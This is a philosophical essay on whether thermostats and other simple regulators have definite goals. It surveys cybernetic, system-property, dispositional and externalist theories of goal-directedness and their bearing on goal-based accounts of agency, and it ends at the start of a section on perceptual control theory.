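# Whether simple regulators such as thermostats have definite goals, and what this means for goal-based accounts of agency

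## What a thermostat does, and the many goals it can be said to have

A thermostat keeps a temperature near a chosen value by switching a heater or cooler on and off. People readily describe it as having a purpose, saying, for example, that it is trying to keep the house at 20 °C. Philosophers and engineers have argued since the 1940s over whether such descriptions are literally true, and they keep returning to the thermostat because it is one of the simplest things people describe this way. If a thermostat has a goal, then having a goal requires neither a mind nor a living body. Otherwise, a theory of goals should be able to explain what people and animals have that a thermostat lacks.

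Even if a thermostat has a goal, we still have to say which one. One observer may say it aims to warm the room, while others may say it aims to bring its own sensor to a certain temperature, to close a switch, or merely to follow a rule. These are different goals, and it is not obvious that any fact about the device makes one of them the right one. This matters because many theories of agency (the capacity to act, as opposed to being acted upon) define an agent as a system that has goals.

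### How a room thermostat works

An old-fashioned room thermostat wired to an electric heater can use a bimetallic strip as its sensor. The strip has two layers of metal that expand by different amounts as they warm. *Thermostats*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, describes the mechanism. As the temperature rises, the strip bends towards the layer that expands less. When it bends far enough, it opens an electrical contact and switches the heater off. As it cools, it straightens and closes the contact again. In the example used here, the strip closes the contact below 19.5 °C and opens it above 20.5 °C.

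On a winter morning the room is at 16 °C. The strip is nearly straight, the contact is closed and the heater runs. The heater supplies heat faster than the walls lose it, so the room warms and the strip bends. The heater keeps running as the temperature passes 20 °C. At 20.5 °C the strip has bent far enough to open the contact, and the heater stops. The room then loses heat to the street and the strip slowly straightens. The heater stays off as the temperature falls past 20 °C. At 19.5 °C the contact closes, and the cycle repeats for as long as it is cold outside.

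The course notes *Relay Control* write this behaviour as a rule with a tolerance *d* on either side of a chosen temperature. Here the chosen temperature is 20 °C and *d* is half a degree:

- if the temperature is at or below 20 − *d*, the heater is on;
- if it is at or above 20 + *d*, the heater is off;
- anywhere between, the heater stays as it was.

The last line means that at 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed most recently. Manufacturers separate the two thresholds on purpose because, as the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control* explains, noise in the reading would keep switching the heater if there were only one. Having two thresholds requires one bit of memory, which some switches store in the shape of the metal. The bimetallic disc in a coffee maker, for example, flips inside out at one temperature and flips back at a somewhat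 lower one. No part of the mechanism has to represent the number twenty. *The Road to Wanting*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the simplest thermostat uses a curved piece of metal and has no numerical representation even of the current temperature.

In negative feedback, the gap between a sensed value and a reference value drives an action that reduces the gap. A cold strip turns on the heat, which then warms the strip. If an electrician wired the contact backwards, so that warmth closed it, a warm room would get steadily hotter. That would be positive feedback, which also makes a microphone howl when it is too close to its loudspeaker. The set point is the value at which a regulator's corrective action stops or reverses. A thermostat with two thresholds strictly has two such values, but by convention the term refers to their midpoint,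 here 20 °C, even though the thermostat doesn't switch at that temperature.

A simple regulator is a device that uses feedback to keep some quantity near a value, without learning or planning. The float valve in a toilet tank is one, and so is the governor that James Watt devised for the steam engine in 1788. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback, describes both. In the governor, the engine drives a shaft that spins two metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and throttle the steam, and when it slows, they drop and let more steam in. A modern thermostat that learns the household's habits is not a simple regulator in this sense.

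### Four ways of redescribing its goal

The rival descriptions of the thermostat's goal differ in where they place it on the causal chain, how broad they make it, where they draw the boundary of the system, and whether they mention an outcome at all.

The causal chain runs from the contact to the people in the room. One can say that the device aims to close its contact whenever the strip straightens far enough or, equally, that it aims to open the contact again, since every period of heating ends that way. One can also say that it aims to keep the strip's curvature between two limits, or the strip's temperature between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. Most people would rather say that it aims at a certain room temperature, and a heating salesman might say that it aims at the occupants' comfort. On an ordinary day all of these goals are achieved together, so nobody has to choose among them.

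A thermostat can keep its own temperature-sensing strip from getting cold while failing to keep the house warm. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* imagines a thermostat set to 68 °F (20 °C) on the wall of a living room, near a roaring fire, while somebody working in the study shivers. Something similar happens in one co-author's home, where new kitchen ovens stand against the other side of the thermostat's wall and the study freezes when dinner is in the oven on a cold day. If the thermostat's goal was a warm house, it failed on those evenings, but if its goal was a certain temperature of its own strip, it did as well as it could, since the strip was never cold. Engineers say that the quantity they want to control is sometimes not the quantity the sensor measures. But that describes what the engineers want, and it remains to be shown that their wants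 determine the device's goal. The same chapter tells of a worker in a nitroglycerin factory who had been ordered to keep a reading below 300 degrees, and whose supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

Even if the goal concerns the room, it could be narrow or broad. It could be a room at exactly 20 °C, which the thermostat achieves for a moment twice in each cycle, or a room anywhere between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, which it achieves nearly all the time. It could also be a room at 19.5 °C or above, with no upper limit. This thermostat controls a heater and no cooler, so it does nothing in July when the room is at 28 °C. This behaviour is equally consistent with having no upper limit and with having a limit of 20.5 °C but no way to cool the room.

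Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call the general difficulty one of granularity. Their example is a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. More abstractly, a list of propositions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ might describe one goal, and the same list with *p*ₙ₊₁ added might describe another. Rajcic and Søgaard find no general way to distinguish a system directed at the first goal from one directed at the second unless the goal is precisely defined in advance, and in the thermostat's case that definition is what is in dispute.

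A regulator's set point sometimes differs from the value it holds. The textbook chapter shows this with a simplified model of a car's cruise control. The speed *y*, in miles per hour, depends on the throttle angle *u* and the steepness of the road *w* by *y* = 10*u* − 5*w*. The controller opens the throttle in proportion to the gap between a reference speed *r* and the actual speed, *u* = 10(*r* − *y*). Together these give *y* = (100*r* − 5*w*)/101, so on a level road with a reference of 65, the car settles at about 64.4. Where such an error matters, engineers commonly raise the reference by 1%, to 65.65, and the car then travels at 65. The correction would be zero only at 65.65, which the car never reaches on a level road. The goal of this cruise control could be said to be either 65.65, the value it corrects towards, or 65, the value it holds.

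So far "the device" has meant the box on the wall, but the boundary can be drawn elsewhere. The strip alone bends when it is warm but holds nothing steady. The strip, contact and heater together act on the room, which is part of their surroundings. If the room is included, the system maintains its own internal temperature as the weather changes, much as a warm-blooded body does. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use the thermostat to illustrate this choice of boundary in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They also borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holding a stick ends at the hand for some purposes and at the tip of the stick for others.

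A thermostat's goal can depend on what we count as part of the thermostat. The textbook chapter plots a day on which a house thermostat's setting rises from 55 to 65 °F at six in the morning. If a householder turned the dial, the thermostat acquired a new goal at six. If a clock inside the thermostat changed the setting, we can just as well say that the goal was always to follow the schedule.

The last difference is between achieving an outcome and following a rule. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) describe the thermostat in both ways. As a reactive device, it obeys the instruction "if temperature is below the command, start heating". As an agent, it makes sure that the temperature stays close to the command. The descriptions are about equally simple, so Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case between a device and an agent. A falling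 stone is not a borderline case, because Newton's laws predict the parabola of its fall and "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain it. Decision theorists call a rule like the thermostat's a policy, which specifies the action a system takes for each input or history of inputs. If the thermostat's goal is to follow its policy, it has never failed, because the policy specifies whatever the thermostat does.

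*The Road to Wanting* describes a thermostat that is supposed to turn on the heater when the temperature is below 70 °F, but whose thermometer is stuck at 67 °F. The heater keeps running and the house overheats. The thermostat fails to produce the intended outcome, a house between 70 and 74 °F, even though it perfectly follows the rule of heating when the reading is low.

These four kinds of difference combine freely, so the list of candidate goals is long. Experiments can help distinguish some of these goals but not others. A fire near the sensor shows which temperature the switching depends on, though people may still disagree about whether the device has failed in that case. But if two thermostats have the same strip and the same contact, no fire, open window or heatwave will make one that aims at exactly 20 °C behave differently from one that aims at the band.

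### Missing evidence and missing facts

A system's goal is underdetermined when the available evidence fits several goals, though one of them may still be the true one. If no fact of any kind makes one of them the true one, the goal is indeterminate.

Tugby's *Teleology*, a 2024 survey of goals and functions in nature, gives an everyday example of underdetermination. A baby cries at night and the parents sleep through it. The crying is consistent with wanting milk, play or a cuddle. Yet most people would assume that the baby wanted something in particular, and that the parents would have learnt something about what it was if they had woken up and tried milk.

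An engineer might know everything about the thermostat, including the curvature of the strip at every temperature, what the device would do in any room and any weather, who built it, and what they had in mind. If all of this still left open whether the goal was exactly 20 °C or the band around it, this would be a candidate case of indeterminacy, because there would be no further facts to discover.

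Moving from underdetermination to indeterminacy requires an argument, and that argument depends on one's theory of what goals are. Tugby illustrates this with the crying baby. On one theory, having a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour that reaches an outcome. The baby's crying reached none, so it is hard to see what could make milk rather than a cuddle the goal, and the problem is then more than the parents' ignorance. Tugby counts this against the theory, since intuitively there is a fact about what the baby wanted. That intuition is much weaker for a thermostat, and a defender of the theory may accept that there is no fact about which goal the thermostat has.

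Writers often confuse the worry that many goals fit one device with a second worry, that every object has some goal that fits it. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate the second by putting a stone in the maze in place of the mouse. The stone cannot move, so its behaviour is trivially as good for reaching the cheese as any behaviour open to it, and a careless definition would count it as wanting the cheese. Abel and colleagues move between the two worries within a single paragraph. They mention a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°, and so fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, and a rock that one can credit with the goal of rolling downhill or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They also cite the finding that behaviour alone does not fix a unique reward function, that is, a numerical scoring of outcomes that the behaviour would serve.

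Answering one of these complaints can leave the other untouched. Suppose that only systems with negative feedback have goals. That rules out stones and Tugby's example of a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, but the working thermostat still has its whole list of candidate goals. Or suppose some principle assigned exactly one goal to every object, such as reaching the lowest point of the bowl for the ball and staying put for the stone. Every goal would then be determinate, but everything would have one. This second complaint, that goals are everywhere, threatens the idea that having a goal distinguishes a system from its surroundings. The thermostat's more specific problem is that it may not have any one goal.

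### From goals to agents

Goal-based accounts of agency hold that having or pursuing goals is necessary, or necessary and sufficient, for being an agent. Such accounts are common. Abel and colleagues build on a definition by the philosophers Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. In Abel and colleagues' version, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts what it does in light of them. The psychologist Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, describes organisms that are agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals. In artificial intelligence, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reviews seven leading definitions of an agent and finds that all of them include goals in some form.

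On the more demanding conception that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls standard, an agent is a being that can act intentionally and for reasons. Proponents usually explain this ability by the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions. A desire or an intention is always for something, so a being that has one already has a goal.

Goal-based accounts do not agree about thermostats. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) refuses the thermostat the title of agent, on the ground that it compares the temperature with its set point and never revises anything. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) notes that some theories would admit a sufficiently complex one, and that most people would balk. Both verdicts concern what a thermostat lacks besides a goal. The argument from the unsettled goal takes a different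 route:

1. Agents are systems with goals.
2. Nothing settles which goal a simple regulator has.
3. A system has a goal only if something settles which goal it has.
4. So simple regulators have no goals (from 2 and 3).
5. So either simple regulators are not agents, or the goal-based account in step 1 fails.

Step 1 needs only the weaker form of the account, on which goals are necessary for agency. Step 2 claims that it is indeterminate which goal a thermostat has. Underdetermination by the evidence would not support this claim, because a thermostat might have a definite goal that observers cannot identify. Step 3 moves from the question of which goal a thermostat has to whether it has one at all. Without this step, a defender of the account could accept step 2 and keep the account unchanged. The final step leaves a choice that logic alone does not settle. Someone convinced that thermostats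 are not agents will read the argument as an explanation of why not, while someone convinced that they are agents, even minimally, will read it as a refutation of the account.

Five views of the thermostat's goal bear on the argument. On the cybernetic view, a system's goal is the outcome it reaches flexibly, from many starting points and despite disturbances. This view goes back to Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that one may interpret as directed at a goal. A view from control theory identifies the goal with the one quantity that the feedback loop holds steady, which an experimenter can find by disturbing the loop, for instance with a candle beside the sensor. A historical view holds that the purposes of makers and users fix an artefact's goal, as natural selection fixes the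 goals of organisms and their parts. Theorists who start from living things deny that simple regulators have any goals of their own. *A Matter of Time* (2026), for example, contrasts a machine, whose goal an outsider specifies in advance, with an organism, whose most basic goal is to go on existing and comes from its own organisation. On the view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system's goals are those that the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it.

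## The view that flexible behaviour fixes the goal

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the product of negative feedback. Wiener and Bigelow then wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. It was one of the founding papers of cybernetics, a field that applied a single theory of control to animals and machines. On the view that grew out of this paper, we discover a system's goal by watching how it behaves in varied circumstances, and a thermostat can have a goal in the same sense as a falcon chasing its prey.

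### The definition of 1943

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed studying any object through its inputs and outputs, ignoring its inner structure. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone or a bird soaring on the wind. They called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event.

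If we apply the paper's distinction between active and passive behaviour strictly, whether a thermostat can be purposeful depends on where we draw its boundary. The box on the wall only controls energy that stays outside it, which the paper counts as passive behaviour. The box, an oil furnace and a full tank together supply their own energy, so their joint behaviour is active and can be purposeful.

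The paper denies that all machines are purposeful. Designers build a roulette wheel to favour no result. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. The paper's example of an intrinsically purposeful machine is a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. A thermostat runs in cycles without ever finishing, like the clock, but it also corrects its own errors, like the torpedo.

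Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow conceded that their definition, with its loose words "may be interpreted", was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but they kept the concept because they thought it useful. Their defence of it begins with voluntary action. Someone who decides to take a drink of water does not choose which muscles to contract, or in what order. The person selects a purpose, and the movements follow. They argued that the purpose in such a case is a physiological fact, and that observers are not free to interpret it as they like. That is plausible for people, but it gives no method for finding the purpose of a machine that does not make decisions.

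"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gains some precision by reserving the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the object responds to the difference between its present state and the final state. This narrower definition includes thermostats and torpedoes that track their targets all the way, but excludes a frog that strikes at a fly too fast to correct its aim. The final state is still the one "interpreted as the purpose", so an observer has to say what the purpose is before measuring the error. In a room at 18 °C, the thermostat's error is two degrees if its goal is 20 °C, and one and a half if its goal is 19.5 °C or above.

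### Taylor's objection

Seven years later, Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, objected to the paper's basic terms in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He argued that if behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a motionless object behaves whenever other things move around it. The paper also never defines "correlation", and Taylor took the word to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation.

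Taylor's main objection was that nobody can single out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. The loose sense of "correlation" makes this easy to see, because a torpedo that strikes a ship reaches a definite relation to the ship, but also to the seabed below, the sailors on deck and the harbour it came from. Perhaps we call the ship the goal only because we know what navies want. A thermostat likewise produces a certain room temperature, curvature of its strip and heating bill, and someone who agrees with Taylor will say that we call the room temperature the goal because we live in the room.

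Rosenblueth and Wiener replied within the year. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes one of their comparisons, of a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human or a mechanism is steering. They also distinguished a machine's goal from its designer's. Tugby reports their point that a weapon might pursue victims whom nobody had meant it to kill. Its designers' purposes would then be a poor guide to its goal. They thought it better to place a system in different situations and observe whether it adjusted to reach the same outcome.

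The weapon is their better example. If machines have goals at all, we cannot always infer them from human intentions. The car is less helpful because we can ask a human driver whether the aim was to kill the man or only to frighten him, but we cannot ask the mechanism. We can run more trials, and if the mechanical car brakes at the last moment every time, running the man down is not its goal. But no trial will distinguish the goal of hitting the man from the goal of bringing the bumper to wherever he is standing.

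In a rejoinder, Taylor admitted having offered no positive account of purpose and supplied one based on belief and desire. The objection about inanimate processes stood, and Taylor credited C. A. Mace with arguing in 1935 that one could plausibly select any actual result of such a process as its goal. Taylor had also found a thesis nearly identical to the cybernetic one in a 1917 paper by R. B. Perry, which used the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

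Mace's version of the worry is about processes in general rather than people in particular. Anything a process brings about could be its goal, so a behavioural theory needs some principle for ruling out most of the candidates.

### Plasticity and persistence

Philosophers of biology were already working on such a principle. E. S. Russell, Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and later Ernest Nagel held that a goal differs from a mere result in the way a system reaches it. On this approach, which Nagel called the system-property theory, whether a system is goal-directed depends on its present behaviour and organisation, not its history, so a thermostat that came together by accident in a scrapyard would have the same goal as one made in a factory.

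The theory rests on two notions, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or along different causal paths. It is persistent with respect to an outcome if, within a certain range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course. A disturbance is whatever would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated for it. Neither definition uses the word "goal" or any word like it, because Braithwaite and Nagel wanted to explain goals in terms of ordinary causes.

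These notions rule out many of Mace's candidate goals. If the ship changes course, the torpedo turns to follow it and ends up at a different distance from its harbour, so they rule out that distance as the torpedo's goal. They rule out the heating bill for the same reason, since it rises in a cold month and nothing in the thermostat brings it down again.

Tugby sets out Nagel's more formal version of the theory. Take a system *S* whose parts can each be in various states, and let *G* be some state of the whole system. Suppose *S* is in *G*, and one part then changes in a way that would take *S* out of *G* if all the other parts stayed the same. Nagel called this a primary variation. *S* is goal-directed towards *G* if the other parts then change so that *S* remains in *G* or heads back to it. The definition can be extended to include variations that come from the surroundings. The wider the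 range of variations for which *S* can compensate, the more goal-directed it is.

Suppose that the room from the earlier example has a 2,000-watt heater and loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the street. Running continuously, the heater can keep the room 20 degrees warmer than the street. Let *G* be the state in which the room is between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. When the street gets colder, the room loses heat faster and would drop out of *G* if the heater ran no longer than before. But the strip straightens sooner, so the heater runs for longer in each cycle and the room stays in *G*. This works for street temperatures from about 0 to 20 °C. Below that range the heater cannot keep up, and above it the system cannot cool the room. The thermostat is therefore plastic and persistent with respect to *G*, within limits that we can calculate.

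With a 3,000-watt heater, the same room would stay in *G* down to −10 °C outside, so on Nagel's measure the whole arrangement would be more goal-directed, although the thermostat is the same. The more important problem here is that we chose *G*. We could instead define *G* as a room at 10 °C or above. The smaller heater can keep the room in that state down to an outside temperature of −10 °C, and hot weather cannot take the room out of it. Cold nights still count as disturbances, since the room would fall below 10 °C without heating, and the heater still compensates for them. So the thermostat is plastic and persistent with respect to "10 °C or above" over a much wider range of weather than with respect to the band around 20 °C. If the range decided between candidate goals, we would have to pick the vaguer one, yet almost nobody would say that a thermostat set to 20 °C aims at 10 °C or above.

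Nagel required the goal state to be distinctive of the system and not an accidental feature of it. On Tugby's reconstruction, the goal is part of what identifies the system. Nagel's requirement may well exclude "10 °C or above" as the goal. It does less to settle whether the goal concerns the room or the strip. A strip with its contact and heater is one system, a heated room is another, and each has its own distinctive steady state. We would have to know which system we were asking about, and if the goal is part of what identifies the system, we would already need to know the goal.

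### Goals that a system never reaches

As stated so far, the theory depends on success, since a system shows that it is plastic by reaching the outcome by several routes. Nissen, one of its critics, called such accounts "trial and success" theories. But systems also fail, as when a decoy draws a missile away from its target. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* describes a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, corrects too strongly and swings more and more widely until it misses. It seems natural to say that this machine had a goal and did not reach it.

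Taylor raised the problem of failure in 1950. The best-known version is from Israel Scheffler's book *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963), which Tugby discusses. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and no mouse comes out. Most people would say that the cat's goal was to catch a mouse, but crouching would also be a way of waiting for a bird or a bowl of cream. Since the cat catches nothing, the outcome does not show which goal it had. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. A theory that explains goals in purely causal terms cannot settle the question by appealing to the cat's intentions.

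A thermostat can be in the cat's position. During a cold spell at −10 °C, the 2,000-watt heater runs day and night and the room stays at 10 °C. Thermostats set to 15 °C or 25 °C would behave in exactly the same way, as would one whose contact had rusted shut. So far this is only underdetermination, because their behaviour would differ in milder weather. But the theory equates having a goal with a pattern of behaviour. If the house burns down before the thaw, the pattern never occurs, and on this theory nothing makes the goal 15 °C rather than 25 °C.

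Some defenders of the theory answered that the system contains a representation of its goal. In 1979 Adams suggested that the position of a thermostat's dial represents its target temperature, which would distinguish the thermostat set to 15 °C from the one set to 25 °C even during the cold spell. Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything. We can read the dial, but the representation has to belong to the thermostat, and if a system can represent a state of affairs that never comes about, it looks very much as if it has a mind. If talk of representation is only a metaphor here, it cannot explain what makes the goal definite. Even if the dial does represent a temperature, it does not show whether that is the temperature of the room or of the strip.

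### What the system would have done

The obvious alternative is to let a system's goal depend on what it would have done in other circumstances. The cat caught nothing, but it would have gone after a mouse if one had appeared. Nagel sometimes wrote this way himself, saying for instance that the kidneys would have adjusted if there had been more or less water in a person's blood. The proposal works well for the thermostats in the cold spell. If the weather had been milder, the one set to 15 °C would have stopped heating at about 15 °C and the one set to 25 °C would have carried on. This difference exists even if the two never actually behave differently.

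Tugby argues that such formulas face a problem that philosophers have also met in trying to define dispositions such as fragility. One might define a live wire as one from which current would flow if a conductor touched it. C. B. Martin imagined a machine that cuts off the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Tugby gives the same kind of case for the cat. Suppose that the cat's owner would put down some salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and that the cat would then lose interest in the mouse. The cat would not catch the mouse, although catching a mouse was its goal until then.

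One can revise the formula to require that the cat keep the relevant psychological properties for long enough. David Lewis repaired the definition of dispositions in a similar way. But some interference leaves the animal unchanged. Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that systematically misses its mark and wounds its victims without killing them. It does so in the actual world and would do so in most others, so the formula implies that the bird's goal is to wound, although in the example it is trying to kill. The formula can also assign too many goals. As Scheffler observed, if a bowl of cream had appeared within the cat's range, the cat would have pursued the cream too.

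These counterexamples all depend on the animal having a real goal that we know independently of what it would do. This is easy to grant for cats and birds, because we credit them with desires. It is less clear for a thermostat that always holds the room at 18 °C with its dial at 20. Its goal could be 20 °C, which it always misses, or 18 °C, which it always reaches. Someone who thinks the goal is whatever the device would bring about can answer "18 °C" and say that the dial is mislabelled. Counterexamples like Ehring's are therefore much weaker against this view of simple regulators than against the same view of animals.

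Another difficulty does affect thermostats. Andrew Woodfield considered adding a condition that no obstacles are present, so that the goal is the outcome the system would have reached if nothing had stood in its way. But we cannot list every possible obstacle. Nor can we define an obstacle as whatever prevents the outcome, because the formula would then be true of any outcome at all, since any outcome occurs unless something prevents it. On a day when the street is at 10 °C, the temperature our room would reach without obstacles depends on what we count as an obstacle. If we count an open window, the room would reach about 20 °C. If we count the opening of the contact, it would reach 30 °C, because the heater would never switch off. We seem to need some prior idea of the goal to treat the window as an obstacle and the contact as part of the regulator at work. Tugby makes a similar complaint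 about attempts to restrict the formula to "ideal" conditions.

Tugby also asks what makes it true that a system would behave in a certain way. If we say that an animal trying to get out of a cave would go through the door because it wants to leave, then the goal explains the behaviour that was supposed to define it. A thermostat's behaviour can be explained without mentioning goals, by how the strip bends and the contact works. This explanation fully accounts for how the thermostat would behave in any weather, but it gives no reason to call one of the resulting states the goal.

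Tugby's own proposal reverses the order of explanation. Many philosophers now think that dispositions are real and irreducible properties, or powers, and that a fragile glass would break because it is fragile. Goal-directedness might likewise be a plastic and persistent power of complex systems. A power is defined by the outcome it is a power for, whether or not that outcome ever happens, so the cat at the empty mousehole has a definite goal even if it never sees a mouse. Tugby leaves open how a power is directed at its outcome. This might resemble the way a thought is about its object, it might involve a relation between properties, or it might be a basic state with no further explanation.

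Tugby wanted to explain how a system can have a goal that it never reaches, and this account does that well. It is less clear that it would help anyone choose among the thermostat's goals. If the heated room has a power to stay near 20 °C, the strip, contact and heater have a power to keep the strip's temperature within its band, and the contact has a power to open when the strip bends. Each power has a definite outcome, but there are several powers. Tugby does not claim that each system has only one goal, but a philosopher who thinks that the thermostat has exactly one would have to say which of these powers is goal-directed, and why the others are not.

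### Marbles and pendulums

The system-property theory also has trouble with things that seem to have no goal. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives the example of a marble in a bowl. The marble settles at the bottom wherever we release it, and returns there if we flick it up the side, so it is plastic and persistent with respect to lying at the bottom. The same is true of a pendulum that returns to rest after a gust of wind, and of nearly anything else that returns to an equilibrium.

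One response is to accept that marbles have goals. Braithwaite, Nagel, Rosenblueth and Wiener all held that plasticity and persistence come in degrees, so a marble could be slightly goal-directed and a homing missile strongly so. Tugby thinks this response is reasonable and suspects that Rosenblueth and Wiener would have accepted it, since their reply to Taylor was willing to count a weighted roulette wheel and a magnetic compass as goal-directed. Nagel was unwilling to count such things, because a term that applied to almost every process would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that defective regulators would always have the wrong goal, since they persist in maintaining the wrong state. That consequence seems easier to accept for machines, such as the thermostat that holds 18 °C, than for organs.

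Nagel instead required that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others at that moment. Bedau tries several interpretations of which variables Nagel meant, but each one either counts some pendulum as goal-directed or excludes a system that plainly has a goal.

Requiring only that the system have at least two independent variables, of any kind, would exclude a marble or a pendulum that moves under gravity alone. It would not exclude a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band, because the band's length depends on temperature, or one that hangs from a balloon, because the pull of gravity changes with altitude. Neither the rubber band nor the balloon gives the pendulum a goal, and most pendulums outside physics textbooks have some extra variable of this sort.

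We might then require two independent restoring forces, which bring the system back to its steady state. The rubber pendulum and the balloon pendulum have only one, gravity. Bedau's example of a genuine case is the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water. If the concentration drifts, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also has two restoring forces, gravity and magnetism, and it has no more of a goal than the other pendulums. The condition also looks too strict for a thermostat, which can correct the temperature only with its heater.

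A further requirement that the two forces work in coordination would exclude the magnetic pendulum. It would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the state of the blood and not to the other.

Perhaps Nagel meant that the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces. All the pendulums fail this test, but so does every working regulator, because a regulator works by matching its corrections to the disturbances. Nagel later allowed for this by discounting any match that the system itself brings about, and used Watt's governor as an illustration. When the governor is not connected to the engine, its arms can be at any spread whatever the engine's speed, so the spread depends on the speed because of the connection and not because of a law of nature. Bedau replies that a bowl is also a structure. If it is shattered, nothing brings the marble back,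 so the marble in its bowl passes the revised test.

The last suggestion Bedau considers is that the causal path from disturbance to correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau responds with a pendulum that combines the earlier ones. It hangs from a balloon on a rubber band, its steel bob swings above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the temperature of its chamber depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. Adding more complications would never give it a goal.

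Bedau's cases are effective against independence of variables, but less so against the requirement of negative feedback. Tugby mentions this requirement as another way to exclude marbles and pendulums, since neither has a sensor that controls a separate supply of energy. But to apply it we have to look inside the system, and the programme of 1943 was to classify behaviour without doing so. From outside, a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl and a marble that a hidden motor pushes back to a mark on a table could follow exactly the same path. If only one of them belongs to a goal-directed system, the difference cannot lie in the flexible behaviour they share. Bedau's own explanation is that equilibrium systems lack goals when their steady state is of no value to anyone or anything, which takes the theory still further from classifying systems by their behaviour alone.

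### Optimizing systems and guiding fields

Two recent theories keep plasticity and persistence as criteria and accept that marbles can meet them. Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, into a smaller target set, even if something perturbs it on the way. Flint accepts that a ball rolling in a valley meets this definition. A room with a working thermostat also meets it. The basin includes configurations in which the room is at 12, 16 or 19 °C, and the target set contains those in which the temperature is within the thermostat's band. Flint's definition applies to the whole arrangement, so it doesn't require a boundary between the regulator and its surroundings.

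However, the definition yields a set of end states, and usually more than one set qualifies. If a system tends to move into a certain set of configurations, it also tends to move into any larger set that contains it, as long as the basin is larger than that set. Choosing the smallest target set would give a definite answer, which for the thermostat on a steady winter's day is the heating cycle. But each configuration in the cycle includes the state of the air, the strip, the contact and the heater. The definition does not single out the air temperature as the goal or treat the position of the contact as a means to it.

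Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea, in *An Externalist Teleology* (2021), look for the source of a system's goal-directedness outside the system. On their theory, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger physical field that surrounds and guides it. For example, a bacterium swimming towards food follows a chemical gradient. Because the gradient extends well beyond the bacterium in every direction, the bacterium can start from many places, or go astray, and still reach the food. The theory explains why plasticity and persistence go together. It also applies widely, and Tugby notes that Babcock has since argued that goal-directedness occurs throughout the non-living world.

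For the bacterium, the field largely fixes an end state, since the gradient leads to the food. The thermostat is a harder case. The natural candidate for its field is the warmth of the air around the strip, but air at 18 °C makes a thermostat set to 20 °C heat the room and leaves one set to 15 °C switched off. The field guides the switching, but the temperature at which the switching stops depends on the strip and the contact. Together, the field and the device fix a range of end states, those in which the strip is between its two switching temperatures. Under ordinary conditions the air is then near 20 °C as well, and the theory gives no reason to call the strip's temperature the goal and the air's a side effect, or the reverse.

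## The view that the goal is the variable the device defends

Flexible behaviour alone does not show whether a thermostat's goal concerns the temperature of its strip or that of the air in the room. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback, gives a reason to choose the strip, because the thermostat senses only the strip's temperature. Here, a device defends a quantity if it cancels most of the effect that disturbances would otherwise have on that quantity. On the control-theoretic view, a regulator's goal is a certain value of the quantity it defends, and we can find out by experiment which quantity that is.

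The view owes most to William T. Powers, a physicist and electrical engineer. As Gary Cziko recounts in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, Powers began work on a feedback theory of human behaviour in the 1950s with two colleagues at a veterans' hospital in Chicago. The theory is now called perceptual control theory.

### Controlling what is sensed

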